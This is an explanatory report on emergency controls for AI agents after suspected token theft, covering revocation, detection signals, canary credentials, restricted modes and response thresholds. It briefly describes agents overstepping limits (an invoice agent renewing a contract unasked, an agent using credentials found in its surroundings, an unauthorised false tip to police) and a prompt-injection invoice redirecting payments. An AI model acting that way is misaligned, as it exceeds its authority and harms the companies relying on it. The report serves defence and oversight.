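# Kill switches for AI agents: restricting an agent after suspected credential theft, and measuring time to contain

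## What is a kill switch for an AI agent, and why does credential theft call for one?

A kill switch for an AI agent is a control outside the agent that removes some or all of its ability to act. Here, an agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. It might search a mailbox, update a customer record or start a payment without a person choosing each step.

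TechTarget, a trade publication, likens a kill switch to the red emergency-stop button beside a factory machine. The comparison fits an agent stuck in a loop better than it fits credential theft. An agent reaches other systems with credentials, which are secrets or signed objects that prove to a service who is calling. A thief who copies one can act as the agent from a different computer, even after the agent itself has been stopped.

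A kill switch for this situation has to reach both the agent and the copy, and it has to work fast because both can send requests at the speed of software. One measure of how fast it works is mean time to contain (MTTC), the average time across a set of incidents from a stated starting event to the point where no further harm can come through the affected access.

### How an agent proves who it is

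OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, compares three ways of handling an invoice. An employee checks it against the purchase order and the supplier's record, notices anything odd and decides whether to ask someone. Conventional software applies fixed rules and stops when an invoice falls outside them. An agent interprets the invoice and related letters, chooses which of its tools to use and adapts when something is missing. The service that receives the agent's request gets only the request and its credential, not the reasoning behind it.

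That credential is often a token. In *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*, a draft report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Galluzzo and Regenscheid (2025) describe the two kinds that matter most for agents. One is the access token, which a service accepts as permission to act. It names its issuer, the user or program it represents and the service meant to accept it. It also carries its time of issue, its period of validity and a digital signature over the whole token. A service that trusts the issuer can check all this without contacting the issuer at each request. This helps the system handle heavy traffic, but a service may go on accepting a token after the issuer has revoked it, or declared it invalid before it expires. Galluzzo and Regenscheid warn that immediate revocation everywhere is not always possible in such systems.

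The agent's software uses a refresh token to get new access tokens from the authorization server, the system that issues tokens. Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend that access tokens last no more than an hour, while refresh tokens may last longer. An administrator can therefore end a session simply by having the server refuse the refresh token and letting the access tokens expire. Canceling every access token individually requires extra machinery, which some services lack.

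Many access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them, including a thief with a copy. A proof-of-possession scheme ties the token to a cryptographic key on the agent's own machine, so a thief who has the token but not the key cannot use it. Galluzzo and Regenscheid want such schemes for refresh tokens that software uses without a person present, but only "where possible". The schemes also give no protection at a service that does not check for the key.

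### An accounts-payable agent with a stolen token

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to handle its bills. The agent reads incoming invoices in a document store, looks up suppliers in a register and prepares payments in a payment service. The payment service sends small payments without approval and holds larger ones until a member of the finance staff approves them. The agent has a separate access token for each of the three services, each valid for 60 minutes, and a refresh token it uses to get the next set.

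At 10:00 the agent receives new access tokens. At 10:05 a thief finds them in a log file that should not have contained them and copies them to a computer abroad. At 10:20 a monitoring system raises an alert about payments to an unfamiliar account, and at 10:22 an engineer ends the agent's process. The process stops within seconds, but stopping it does not invalidate the thief's copy of the payment token, which still has a valid signature and 38 minutes left before it expires. The thief can keep creating small payments until 11:00.

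If the log file also held the refresh token, the thief's access does not end at 11:00. Shortly before then, the thief can exchange the refresh token for a new access token, and can keep doing this until the refresh token expires or somebody revokes it.

Suppose instead that the engineer revokes the tokens and leaves the process running. After a theft, revoking the tokens matters more than stopping the process, but it isn't enough. OpenAI treats stopping execution and revoking authority as separate operations because ending a task might not invalidate a token that another service already holds, and revoking a credential does not halt work already under way. If the hypothetical agent keeps running and obtains replacement tokens, it will also write those to the same log file, where the thief can collect them.

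A stolen token is also less serious than a stolen signing key, the secret an issuer uses to sign all its tokens. Galluzzo and Regenscheid describe an attack in which foreign actors used such a key to forge tokens and took more than 60,000 emails from a single US agency. Switching off one agent would not stop an attack like that. The issuer has to withdraw the key, and the services that trusted it have to stop trusting it.

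### From theft to containment

Five events took place that morning at the invented company, and the time between them matters as much as the events. The theft happened at 10:05. Detection, the moment a person or program had grounds for suspicion, came at 10:20. The stop order, an instruction from a person or program to restrict or stop the agent, followed at 10:22. In enforcement, the server that runs the agent, the authorization server and the three services each carry out that order. Containment is the point after which neither the thief nor the agent can cause further harm through the affected access.

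If the authorization server refuses the refresh token at 10:22 but the payment service does not act on revocation, the incident is not contained until 11:00, when the last copied access token expires. The enforcement time, from stop order to containment, is 38 minutes. A log that marked the incident as contained when the process ended would record containment 38 minutes too early.

No kill switch can help during the 15 minutes before the alert. In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, Ariel Parnes, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, says that "a brake doesn't tell you when to press it" and that the hard part is knowing which agent to stop. His company has an interest in selling detection, but the sequence of events supports his point, because a fast switch shortens only the time after the order to stop the agent.

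Containment does not undo harm already done, either. It does not bring back a payment sent at 10:15, and the thief still has any supplier bank details taken from the register. OpenAI's guide divides incident response into stopping, containing, recovering and learning, and dealing with money and data already lost belongs to recovery.

### Theft, planted instructions and overreach

Credential theft is the main case here, but an agent's access can do harm in two other ways.

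An outsider can mislead the agent with planted instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. For example, a fraudster might send the accounts-payable agent an invoice with a line of text claiming that the supplier has changed banks and that all open bills should go to a new account. The agent treats this text as an instruction and makes the bad payment with its own token, so the credential never leaves the company.

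An agent can also exceed its task without anyone prompting it to. In OpenAI's example, an invoice agent notices that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. Even if the vendor is approved and the amount is within the limit, renewing the subscription means entering a contract, which nobody gave the agent the job of doing. CrowdStrike, a security company that sells a kill switch, likewise warns that agents can take unauthorised actions "even when no adversary is involved".

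In all three cases, the payment service can receive the same thing, a valid token and a well-formed request for a payment that should not happen, so responders may not know for some time which case they are facing. The first steps are the same for each. Someone orders a stop, the agent loses its power to do damage (entirely, or by going into a restricted mode that leaves it a few low-risk permissions), and the responders withdraw the authority behind the bad requests and trace what those requests changed.

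After that, the three cases need different repairs. In a theft, the agent itself may be working correctly, and it can return to work with new credentials once the company has closed the leak. New credentials don't fix an agent that has been reading planted instructions, because the text may still be in the invoice store or the agent's memory and could mislead it again. An agent that overreached needs narrower permissions or an approval step it cannot skip. Theft is also the only one of the three cases in which ending the agent's process doesn't stop whoever is causing the harm.

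The causes can also overlap. A planted instruction might mislead the agent into sending its own token to an outside address, which would be credential theft.

### One name for several controls

Vendors, journalists and officials use "kill switch" for controls that have little in common beyond their purpose. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* applies the term to OpenAI's procedure for pausing its own agents and to a proposal for computer chips that would refuse to run without a licence. The Indian Express' *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an 'off switch' for misbehaving AI agents* reports that a panel of experts in California is to consider a kill switch that would completely stop an advanced AI system. These controls are very different from one that stops a single company's invoice agent. Even among products for ordinary businesses, the term covers different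 mechanisms.

CrowdStrike's AI Kill Switch, launched in November 2026, acts on the running program. An administrator stops the agent, a policy keeps it from restarting on the same machine, and it loses access to the organization's network. At launch, the product stopped agents at a gateway, a component outside the agent that receives all its requests and can refuse them. The ability to terminate an agent on the machine where it runs was to follow "soon". CrowdStrike's announcement lists no step that revokes credentials, so a token already copied to a computer abroad would have to be dealt with separately.

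MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, the documentation for a competing product, describes a switch that cuts an agent off from its AI model. The agent's requests to the model pass through a proxy, which rejects them once an administrator quarantines the agent. Without the model, the agent cannot decide what to do next. This does not stop a thief who has the payment token, because the thief can use it without going through the agent's model or the proxy. MuleSoft's announcement of the product says the switch also instantly revokes the agent's tokens and blocks the credentials it relies on, and Axios repeats the claim about credentials. But the administrator steps in the documentation do not include revoking tokens, so a buyer worried about theft would do well to test that claim before relying on it.

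Okta, which sells identity software, gives the term another meaning. An administrator manually disables the agent's record, the application linked to it and the authorization server that issues its tokens. The agent can then get no new tokens, but those it already has stay valid until they expire or an administrator revokes them. At the invented company, this would stop a thief from using the refresh token, but the copied access tokens would keep working until 11:00.

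Other products can restrict an agent's tools. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* mentions one from the company Straiker that can suspend a single agent or revoke its access to particular tools and data.

The table sets these mechanisms against the two things that a theft obliges the company to stop.

| Control | Effect on the agent's process | Effect on the thief's copies |
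|---|---|---|
| End the process | Stops | None |
| Block the model | Runs on, but cannot choose new actions | None |
| Block the tools at a gateway | Runs on, but its requests fail | Useless only at services that accept requests solely through the gateway |
| Refuse new tokens | Loses access as its tokens expire | Refresh token useless at once; access tokens work until they expire |
| Revoke access tokens already issued | Runs on, but loses access at each service that honours the revocation | The same loss of access; a copied refresh token can still obtain new ones |

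No single row is enough. For the accounts-payable agent, a stop order must end or restrict the process, refuse the refresh token, and make three separate services reject access tokens that still look valid.

All of these controls operate outside the agent, because a misled agent may be following someone else's instructions when the order to stop arrives, and a thief with a copied token is running separate software that instructions to the agent can't reach. TechTarget gives a more sweeping reason, that an agent able to ignore a kill command will ignore it. It offers no evidence for this, but the design doesn't depend on it.

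## How can a system tell that an agent's credential may have been stolen?

At the invented company, the first sign of trouble was the 10:20 alert about payments to an unfamiliar account. A copied token is identical to the original, so signs of theft have to come from how someone uses it, such as where a request comes from, what the request is for, or whether the same token has been used before.

In their draft for NIST, Galluzzo and Regenscheid call this compromise detection and recommend it for refresh tokens that software uses without a person present. NIST (2026) replaced the draft with a final version on September 15. The changes that Biometric Update's *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* describes mostly concern signing keys. According to Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026), the final version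 advises organizations to collect records of token use and check them for signs of stolen credentials. The final version extends its token protections to AI agents but leaves their wider identity problems to later standards.

### A refresh token used twice

OAuth, an open standard that many services use to issue access and refresh tokens, allows an authorization server to make each refresh token valid for only one use. When the agent exchanges its refresh token for a new access token, the server also sends a new refresh token and marks the old one as used. If the server receives the used token again, two parties may have copies of it.

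Suppose the thief at the invented company copied a one-time refresh token at 10:05 and exchanged it at 10:30 for a new access token and a replacement refresh token. At 10:58 the agent tries to renew its access with the original refresh token, which it has held since 10:00. The server has already marked that token as used, so it raises an alarm. If the agent had renewed first, the thief's attempt would have raised the alarm instead. The server can't determine from the second use which of the two is the thief, so the usual response is to revoke every token descended from the original and issue the agent new ones.

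This alarm depends on both the agent and the thief trying to renew. In this example, it comes 28 minutes after the thief's exchange. If an engineer had ended the agent's process at 10:22, the alarm would never have come, because only the thief would still have been renewing. The check also misses a thief who took only access tokens, which can normally be used many times. For high-risk applications, Galluzzo and Regenscheid suggest single-use access tokens, which let a service refuse any token it has already accepted.

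A thief may need a stolen refresh token only once, to create a new credential. *The Token Was Not a Session. It Was a Signing Dependency* (Wes, 2026), a post on a security vendor's blog, describes a simulated attack by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in which testers used a stolen refresh token to create an application credential that survived the defenders' first response. A check for repeated use of the refresh token would not catch later use of the new credential, so creating a credential should trigger its own alert. Help Net Security reports that the final NIST guide recommends monitoring changes to permissions and configurations.

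The same alarm can go off when nothing has been stolen. If the server's reply is lost on the way, the agent never receives its replacement token and tries again with the old one. An agent can also reuse an old token if it shares a stored token with another copy of itself, or if an engineer has restored it from a backup. Some servers accept a reused token for a short period to allow for this, but a thief can also use the token during that period.

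### A token without its key, or at the wrong service

Proof-of-possession schemes, which tie a token to a cryptographic key, can reveal a theft as well as prevent misuse. In one common form, the agent's software signs a small proof for each request with a private key that stays on its own machine. The token carries a fingerprint of the matching public key, and the service checks the proof against it. If a thief sends the token without a valid proof, the service refuses the request and can raise an alarm at the first attempt. At the invented company, this would have blocked the first false payment and exposed the theft.

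The scheme does not catch a thief who controls the agent's machine and can make its software sign requests. It also misses planted instructions, because the agent then signs the bad request itself. False alarms can occur when an agent restarts on a new machine with a new key but loads an old token from storage. An engineer can often confirm or rule this out quickly by checking whether anyone moved or restarted the agent just before the alarm. A wrongly set clock can also make a proof fail, since proofs usually include the time of signing.

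A token can also be sent to the wrong service. If the thief tries the supplier-register token on the payment service, the service named in the token won't match. Galluzzo and Regenscheid's draft requires the service to refuse such a token and recommends an immediate security alert. A careful thief can avoid this mistake by reading the token first, because many tokens are signed but not encrypted. A faulty update that makes the agent send the wrong token to a service would trigger the same alert.

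### Use from an unfamiliar place

The draft also lists location and "velocity" among the signals that can reveal a stolen token. For a human user, a velocity check typically tests whether anyone could have traveled between the locations of two logins in the time between them. An agent that runs in one data center does not travel, so a company can apply a stricter rule by registering the agent's machine or network address and treating requests from anywhere else as suspect.

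A finer check identifies the workload, which is the particular running program making the request. If the cloud platform can verify that a request comes from the accounts-payable agent, another program on the same network cannot pass for the agent just by having a familiar address. At the invented company, either check would have flagged the computer abroad on its first request, provided that the payment service ran the check or promptly sent its records to a system that did.

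A thief working from a compromised machine on the company's own network has a familiar address, so an address check can miss the theft. If the check looks only at the country or cloud provider, a thief can pass it by renting a server in the right place. False alarms are common when operations staff move an agent or change the network. For example, they may restart the agent in another region during an outage, or a network change may give all its requests a new external address. The monitoring system needs notice of such changes before the agent resumes work, or each one will look like a theft.

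### Unusual actions

Monitoring software records an agent's normal behavior as a baseline and flags departures from it. For an accounts-payable agent, the baseline might include the suppliers it pays, the usual amounts and the number of requests per minute. Galluzzo and Regenscheid's draft requires organizations to feed records of token use into their central security monitoring, where analysts can compare them with other events.

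A thief who stays close to the agent's normal behavior may escape notice, especially if the agent has broad permissions. In *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here*, Kovalsky gives the example of Drift, an AI sales chat agent whose tokens attackers stole in August 2025. The attackers used Drift's existing access to take data from more than 700 organizations. Kovalsky, who works for the security company Netskope, argues that checks made during a session usually look for human signals such as location and device state. An agent can log in once and then call many tools without triggering another check.

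His employer sells security products, but participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop raised a similar concern. They found that ordinary monitoring of networks, devices and identities may not capture an agent's unauthorized actions, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

One remedy is to build the baseline from the records of the services that receive the agent's requests. A co-founder of Mitiga recommends this in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, partly because the agent cannot alter those records. The article mentions a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police, which went undetected for 72 days. The incident was not a credential theft, but it shows that an agent's unauthorized action can go unnoticed that long even at a company that builds AI agents.

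Comparing the agent's log with the receiving service's log can help distinguish a stolen credential from a misled agent. A thief's requests never pass through the agent's software, so a fraudulent payment made with a stolen credential should appear in the payment service's log but not in the agent's. If planted instructions misled the agent into making the payment, it should appear in both. A gap in the agent's log can produce the same mismatch as a theft, so responders should check that the log is complete before concluding that the credential was stolen.

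Neither the baseline nor the comparison works well if several agents share a credential. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* notes that shared or borrowed credentials can make it impossible to tell which agent acted and for whom.

Agents are also more likely than conventional software to behave unusually for innocent reasons. The accounts-payable agent may pay a new supplier, process a month's invoices in one morning or choose a different series of tools after a model update. A baseline loose enough to allow all this also makes it easier for a thief to go unnoticed.

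### A secret in public code

Companies and code-hosting sites run scanners that search public code for credentials. Many issuers give their keys a recognizable prefix or format, which makes this search practical. When the scanner finds a match, it can notify the issuer or the owner.

A match suggests that a key was exposed, but it doesn't establish that anyone copied it. Matches matter most for long-lived keys, because an access token that lasts an hour may expire before anyone reads the alert. The scanner misses keys that have no recognizable format or are outside the places it searches. It would not have found the invented company's tokens, which were in a private log file. False matches include sample keys in documentation and old keys that no longer work. If an exposed key still works, the company should replace it without waiting for signs of misuse.

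### Planted credentials

A canary credential is a fake planted so that any use of it raises an alarm. A company could put a fake payment token in the log file where the real ones had leaked. No employee or program needs that token, so even one attempt to use it is suspicious, and the company doesn't have to know what normal behavior looks like to detect it. The attempt shows that someone has read the file, so any real credentials stored there may also have been stolen.

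A canary token raises no alarm if a thief takes the real token and ignores the fake one. Even if the thief does try the canary, that may happen long after the theft. False alarms can come from an employee who finds the canary token and tests it, a security scanner that checks whether the keys it discovers still work, or possibly an AI agent. @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, a Japanese article about a NIST blog post from August 2026, includes a warning that agents may find credentials left in their surroundings and use them to gain more access.

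In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026), an independent researcher, tested canaries against AI attackers in four small studies. Ghifiardi built an imitation records service with invented data, and an AI agent tried to export the records, which required a key. The service had a deliberate weakness, a debugging page that showed the real key to anyone who opened it.

In the first study, Ghifiardi left that weakness in place and put fake assets elsewhere on the service. He ran each of the two versions of the trap once. Both times, a model with 9.7 billion parameters ignored all the fake assets, read the real key on the debugging page, and exported the records within six requests. For the next study, he closed the leak and put the canary where the real key had been.

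That study had 60 sessions with a different model, of 4 billion parameters, divided equally among three conditions.

| Condition | What the debugging page returned | Sessions with records exported | Sessions in which the gateway cut off the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Hardened | A "not found" error | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Defended | A canary credential | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

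Ghifiardi matched the sessions in sets of three, one from each condition. In all 20 comparisons between baseline and defended sessions, the attacker succeeded only in the baseline. If the defense had made no difference, the probability of all 20 favoring the same condition would be 2 × (1/2)^20, or about two in a million. But the hardened service prevented exports just as well, so removing the leak explains all the protection the study measured. The canary served to identify the attacker and let the gateway cut it off. In the one defended session where this didn't happen, the model opened the page but tried an unrecognized credential instead of the canary, then ran out of turns.

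Even the protection from hardening is uncertain, because zero successes in 20 sessions is compatible with a true success rate as high as 16.1%, the upper end of Ghifiardi's 95% confidence interval. The task instructions also told the model where to find the debugging page and the export function, so the study did not test whether an attacker could find another way in.

Ghifiardi's best-known speed figure, 303 milliseconds, comes from a separate study, not from the 60 sessions. In a single run on Google Cloud, he gave an attacking client a valid token and had it log in to a honeypot, a fake server set up only to attract intruders. The honeypot's alert went to the gateway, which began refusing that client's requests. The first refused export came within 303 milliseconds of the start of the login, including some measurement delay. The system's log shows that the gateway blocked the client 13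 milliseconds after the honeypot recorded the login. A legitimate client made 100 requests after the block, and all succeeded. An earlier version of the gateway took 266 milliseconds, also in a single run.

This is good evidence that software can start refusing requests well under a second after an alert when one gateway controls all access. It is weaker evidence for the invented company, where revocation has to reach three separate services. The gateway also blocked the client's network address, not the token it held, so a thief who sent the same token from another machine would have counted as a new client.

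The 303 milliseconds also exclude any time before the intruder touches a trap. In one exercise of the fourth study, several AI attackers worked at once, and the gateway caught three of them when they used the canary, a fake credential it had served them 39, 54 and 59 seconds earlier. Until then, the canary could not have distinguished them from harmless visitors.

Another exercise in the fourth study produced the false alarm most relevant to companies that run their own agents. A legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions, but it opened the debugging page and used the credential it found there instead, so the gateway cut it off. This happened in one of only three exercises that included a legitimate agent run by a model, which is too few to estimate how often it would happen. In another of the three, the agent saw the bait and left it alone. Still, the false alarm contradicts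 the usual assumption that only an intruder uses a canary credential. Ghifiardi recommends treating such use as strong but inconclusive evidence and choosing a response that is easy to reverse, such as the 15-minute block his gateway imposed.

All four studies used small models and one synthetic target, and the speed measurements and group exercises were single runs. A larger model might recognize the bait and avoid it, which would make the canary less effective against attackers. It might also keep more reliably to its assigned key, which would make false alarms rarer. Ghifiardi's results can't show whether either would happen.

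### Why most alarms can be false

If theft is much rarer than ordinary work, most of a detector's alarms can be false even when it rarely flags an ordinary session. Suppose a company's agents run 100,000 sessions, 10 of which involve a stolen credential. A detector that catches 90% of the thefts and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of the other sessions would raise 9 correct alarms and about 100 false ones.

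The detector gives 9 true alarms. It also gives about 100 false ones, because 0.1% of 99,990 is 99.99. The chance that any one alarm is right is therefore

9 ÷ (9 + 99.99) ≈ 0.08, or about 8%.

Catching all 10 thefts would barely change this, since only about 9% of alarms would be correct. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% instead would help far more. The company would get about 10 false alarms, and 47% of alarms would be correct.

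The same arithmetic applies to canaries. If ordinary sessions almost never touch a canary, nearly every alarm is real, which makes canaries attractive. The legitimate agent that used one is a serious problem because if one ordinary session in a thousand does the same, the canary has the same false-alarm rate as the detector in the example, and most of its alarms will be false.

The company could require two signals before treating a case as theft. Suppose a second detector has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently. Both would go off in about 8 of the 10 thefts and in only 0.1 ordinary sessions a year, so a double alarm would be right about 99% of the time. However, the company would miss about two thefts instead of one.

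In practice, the mistakes are often related. If an engineer moves the agent to a new machine in another region, the move can set off both the location check and the missing-key check, so the second alarm adds little evidence of theft. An unusual payment and a request missing from the agent's own log are more useful together, because an innocent event is less likely to cause both.

Even the single alarm is worth attention, because it raises the chance that a session involves theft from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 12. But if the company shut an agent down completely at every alarm, it would interrupt about 100 legitimate sessions a year to stop 9 thefts. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much work each false alarm interrupts and how much a thief could do while someone investigates.

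## What does restricted mode take away, and when should it start automatically?

When an alarm goes off, restricted mode removes the permissions a thief could use to do the most harm until somebody finds out what caused the alarm. It is a middle course between shutting the agent down at every alarm and waiting for proof while a thief keeps working.

For the accounts-payable agent, the line between what restricted mode allows and what it blocks is fairly clear. Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch*, an opinion article on business controls, notes that a company can let software review invoices without letting it release money or change a supplier's bank details. The agent can keep reading invoices and drafting payments while a member of the finance staff sends them, so the work continues, but more slowly.

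### Four states for one agent

The company could define four states for the agent and decide in advance how it enters and leaves each one.

| State | What the agent may do | What puts it there | Evidence to keep | Who may restore it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Read invoices, look up suppliers, send small payments | Ordinary operation | The agent's log and the logs of all three services | Not applicable |
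| Restricted | Read invoices and draft payments for staff to send | One credible alarm | Also the alarm, the time of the stop order and every refused request | The engineer on duty if the alarm was false, otherwise the head of security |
| Isolated | Run without access to any real system | Evidence of misuse, or an attempt to get around the restriction | Also a copy of the agent's memory and of everything it recently read | The heads of security and finance together |
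| Terminated | Nothing | A compromised machine, or a failed isolation | Also copies of the machine's disk and working memory | The same two people, after engineers rebuild the agent |

The restriction has to apply to anyone holding a stolen copy of the agent's token, as well as to the agent. Either the payment service must refuse payments from the agent's identity, or the company must revoke the old token and issue one without permission to pay.

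Reading is harder to restrict, because if the agent keeps its old token for the document store, the thief can keep using it to copy invoices. The company therefore needs to replace that token too, with a read-only one tied to the agent's machine. A company whose invoices are very sensitive might remove read access as well.

The agent should also lose any power it could use to escape the restriction, such as creating credentials, changing its own permissions or starting other agents. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), a design largely from the bank Barclays for supervising agents, notes that restricting one agent may require revoking the permissions of the agents it has started. Otherwise those agents could do the forbidden work in its place.

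Moving an agent from restricted mode to isolation requires stronger evidence. A fraudulent payment that appears in the payment service's log but not in a complete agent log would be enough. So would a request made with the new read-only token from an unfamiliar address, because it would mean that credentials are still leaking. To isolate the agent, the company revokes all the agent's credentials and cuts its connections to real systems. According to Gulf News, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised in August 2026 that emergency controls may need to restrict network access and interrupt an agent's link to the infrastructure running its model.

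Isolation helps most with planted instructions, because responders can leave the model connected and watch what the agent tries to do. It reveals much less about a thief who has copied a token.

Termination ends the process and erases anything held only in working memory, so responders should copy that memory first if it is safe to do so. The agent can skip states. If the thief controls the agent's machine, the company should go straight to termination, because the thief could use new credentials as soon as they arrived. A program may move the agent to a stricter state, but only a person should move it back.

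### Restoring access

If the company lifts the restriction after a theft by reactivating the old tokens, the thief's copies start working again along with the agent's. New tokens prevent this only if the company has closed the leak. At the invented company, an engineer would first stop the software from writing tokens to the log file, then move the existing file to protected storage as evidence, and then issue new tokens.

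A person has to check the result because monitoring can't show that a theft is over. A thief whose requests start to fail may wait, so an hour without alarms doesn't show that the thief has given up. Ghifiardi's gateway lifted its block after 15 minutes, which suits an alarm that is likely to be false. After a real credential theft, the same rule would let the thief back in if the stolen credential was still valid.

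The person checking should review everything done with the stolen credentials since the leak began. In this case, that means looking for payments missing from the agent's log, altered bank details in the supplier register and, most importantly, new credentials or permissions. *Known compromised IAM user access key*, a guide from the monitoring company Datadog, similarly recommends disabling a leaked cloud key and reviewing every action performed with it.

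If the engineer finds that the alarm was false, for example because a colleague had just moved the agent to another machine, the company can quickly restore the agent's normal permissions. Replacing its credentials is still sensible, because that takes little work and the innocent explanation might be wrong. After a confirmed theft, the company could restore permissions in stages, with staff approving even small payments for the first few days.

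MuleSoft's product has a single Restore command that returns an agent to the exact state it held before the stop. MuleSoft argues that this makes it reasonable to act early on a suspicion, because a mistaken stop causes only a few seconds of downtime. That is a good argument when the agent was stuck in a loop, but after a theft, restoring the earlier state is a mistake if it includes the credentials the thief copied.

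### Stopping part of an agent's work

MI9 has four levels of containment that stop short of terminating the agent. At the first level, the agent keeps working under closer monitoring, and a person must approve its high-risk decisions. At the second, it may finish its current task but may not form new plans or change its goals until someone has reviewed them. At the third, it loses certain tools or gets read-only versions of them. At the fourth, it moves to a controlled environment where its tools return realistic but false responses, so that responders can observe it without risk to real systems.

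Wang and colleagues reserve termination for cases where these levels fail, because an abrupt stop can itself do harm. In their example, stopping a trading agent mid-task may leave a bank's investments unprotected against a fall in price. An abrupt stop can also corrupt the agent's saved state or remove an agent that was supervising others.

The paper gives sample triggers for a trading agent at an investment bank. Closer monitoring starts when the agent strays more than two standard deviations from its usual strategy, restriction when it touches a financial instrument it has no authority to trade, and isolation when its position exceeds 150% of the limit. A program combines such signals and picks the level of response. The response is more severe for agents with more autonomy, even when the violation is the same.

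The evidence that this works is thin. Wang and colleagues tested MI9 on 1,033 synthetic scenarios. It detected 99.81% of violations but blocked only 57.8% of attempts, while the two monitoring setups they compared it with blocked 11.6% and 2.0%. Google's Gemini models generated the scenarios and logs and calculated the scores, so the results are weak evidence of how MI9 would perform with real agents. The list of attack types has no separate entry for stolen credentials. MI9 also depends on events reported from the agent's own software, so it would not detect a thief using a copied token on another computer.

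MuleSoft's product also lets an administrator choose how much activity to stop: a single request, a session, one running copy of an agent, or a whole tenant, meaning everything that one customer organization runs on the platform. Stopping one session may be enough if planted instructions have affected only that conversation. After a credential theft, the stop has to cover everything the credential can reach, because the thief can start another request or session.

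If several agents share a credential, the company cannot restrict one without restricting them all. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert advises technical staff to list their agents and give each one its own identity, so that they can limit or revoke its access separately.

MuleSoft also says that each stop leaves a record of who intervened, what the stop affected and when. The record is hash-chained, so each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before it, and changing an old entry breaks the chain. This helps investigators establish when someone ordered the stop, but it doesn't prove that the thief's access ended then.

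### Amazon's automatic quarantine

Amazon Web Services (AWS) already restricts some stolen access keys automatically. These keys are long-lived, and any program can use them, including an agent. When AWS believes a key has leaked, it attaches a quarantine policy to the user account that owns the key. It does this automatically for keys it finds in public code on GitHub, according to *AWS Launches Improvements for Key Quarantine Policy* (Clark, 2024), a blog post from the security company Sysdig.

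The policy is a list of forbidden actions, so any action not on the list stays available if the account already had permission for it. AWS (2024) states in the third version that the policy is meant to limit fraud that leads to unauthorized charges, without affecting existing resources.

| Area | Forbidden by the policy | Missing from the list |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | Launching and starting servers | Stopping or deleting servers |
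| Accounts and permissions | Creating users and keys, changing permissions, detaching policies | Switching to another role that the account may already use |
| Stored files | Reading, listing and deleting files | Adding or overwriting files |
| Email | Checking sending limits and sender identities | Sending messages |
| AI models | Running models on Amazon's Bedrock service | Running models elsewhere |

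Without the ban on detaching policies, a thief could use the stolen key to remove the quarantine. The ban on creating keys stops the thief from making a second credential that would outlast the first.

The quarantine might disrupt the agent more than the thief. Suppose the accounts-payable agent used the leaked key both to read invoices stored at AWS and to run its model on Bedrock. The quarantine would block both, leaving the agent unable to work, but the thief could still delete servers or overwrite files if the account had permission.

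AWS has good reason to use a list of forbidden actions, because it doesn't know what each customer's key is for and wants to avoid breaking systems that depend on it. A company restricting its own agent knows the agent's job, so it can list the few actions the agent may still take and refuse everything else, including actions nobody thought to forbid.

A list of forbidden actions also needs frequent revision, because a thief can use any action it omits. AWS published the first version of its list in August 2020 (AWS, 2020) and the second in April 2021 (AWS, 2021). Clark reports that an October 2024 update added about 29 actions, and AWS last edited the third version in March 2026.

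The AWS policy shows that a large provider will accept some disruption when a key is exposed, without waiting for anyone to misuse it. The policy does not specify how soon after a leak the quarantine begins, so it is not evidence that an automatic restriction takes effect within seconds. Restoring access is slower by design. AWS tells customers not to remove the policy themselves and to follow the instructions in a support case.

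### When an alarm justifies automatic action

Let p be the chance that an alarm comes from a real theft, L the loss that the company would avoid by acting at once if it does, and C the cost of acting if the alarm is false. Acting is worthwhile on average when

pL > (1 − p)C

Adding pC to both sides gives p(L + C) > C. The company should therefore act when

p > C ÷ (C + L)

Suppose a thief could send $1,000 a minute in small payments, and a person would need 20 minutes to investigate an alarm and respond. Acting at once avoids a loss of $20,000. If restriction costs $200 in staff time to send payments by hand, its threshold is 200 ÷ 20,200, or about 1%. If a full shutdown costs $50,000 in late fees, delayed deliveries and unfinished work, its threshold is 50,000 ÷ 70,000, or about 71%.

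The alarm in the earlier example, with its 8% chance of being a real theft, therefore justifies restriction but not shutdown. Restriction saves an expected $1,600 (8% of $20,000), against an expected false-alarm cost of $184 (92% of $200). Shutdown saves the same $1,600 but has an expected false-alarm cost of $46,000. Restriction would still be worthwhile if the 8% estimate were several times too high.

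The result depends heavily on how long a person would take to respond.

| Time until a person can act | Loss avoided by acting at once | Threshold for a $200 restriction | Threshold for a $50,000 shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | $2,000 | 9.1% | 96.2% |
| 20 minutes | $20,000 | 1.0% | 71.4% |
| 2 hours | $120,000 | 0.2% | 29.4% |

If an engineer can reliably respond within two minutes, the 8% alarm doesn't quite justify even an automatic restriction. At night, when nobody may look at the alarm for two hours, it easily justifies one. A company could reasonably have one rule for office hours and another for nights and weekends.

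The calculation overstates the benefit of immediate shutdown because it assumes the company would otherwise do nothing until a person responds, when it could restrict the agent first. If restriction prevents $19,000 of the $20,000 loss, immediate shutdown avoids only the remaining $1,000, and the threshold for shutdown rises to 50,000 ÷ 51,000, or about 98%.

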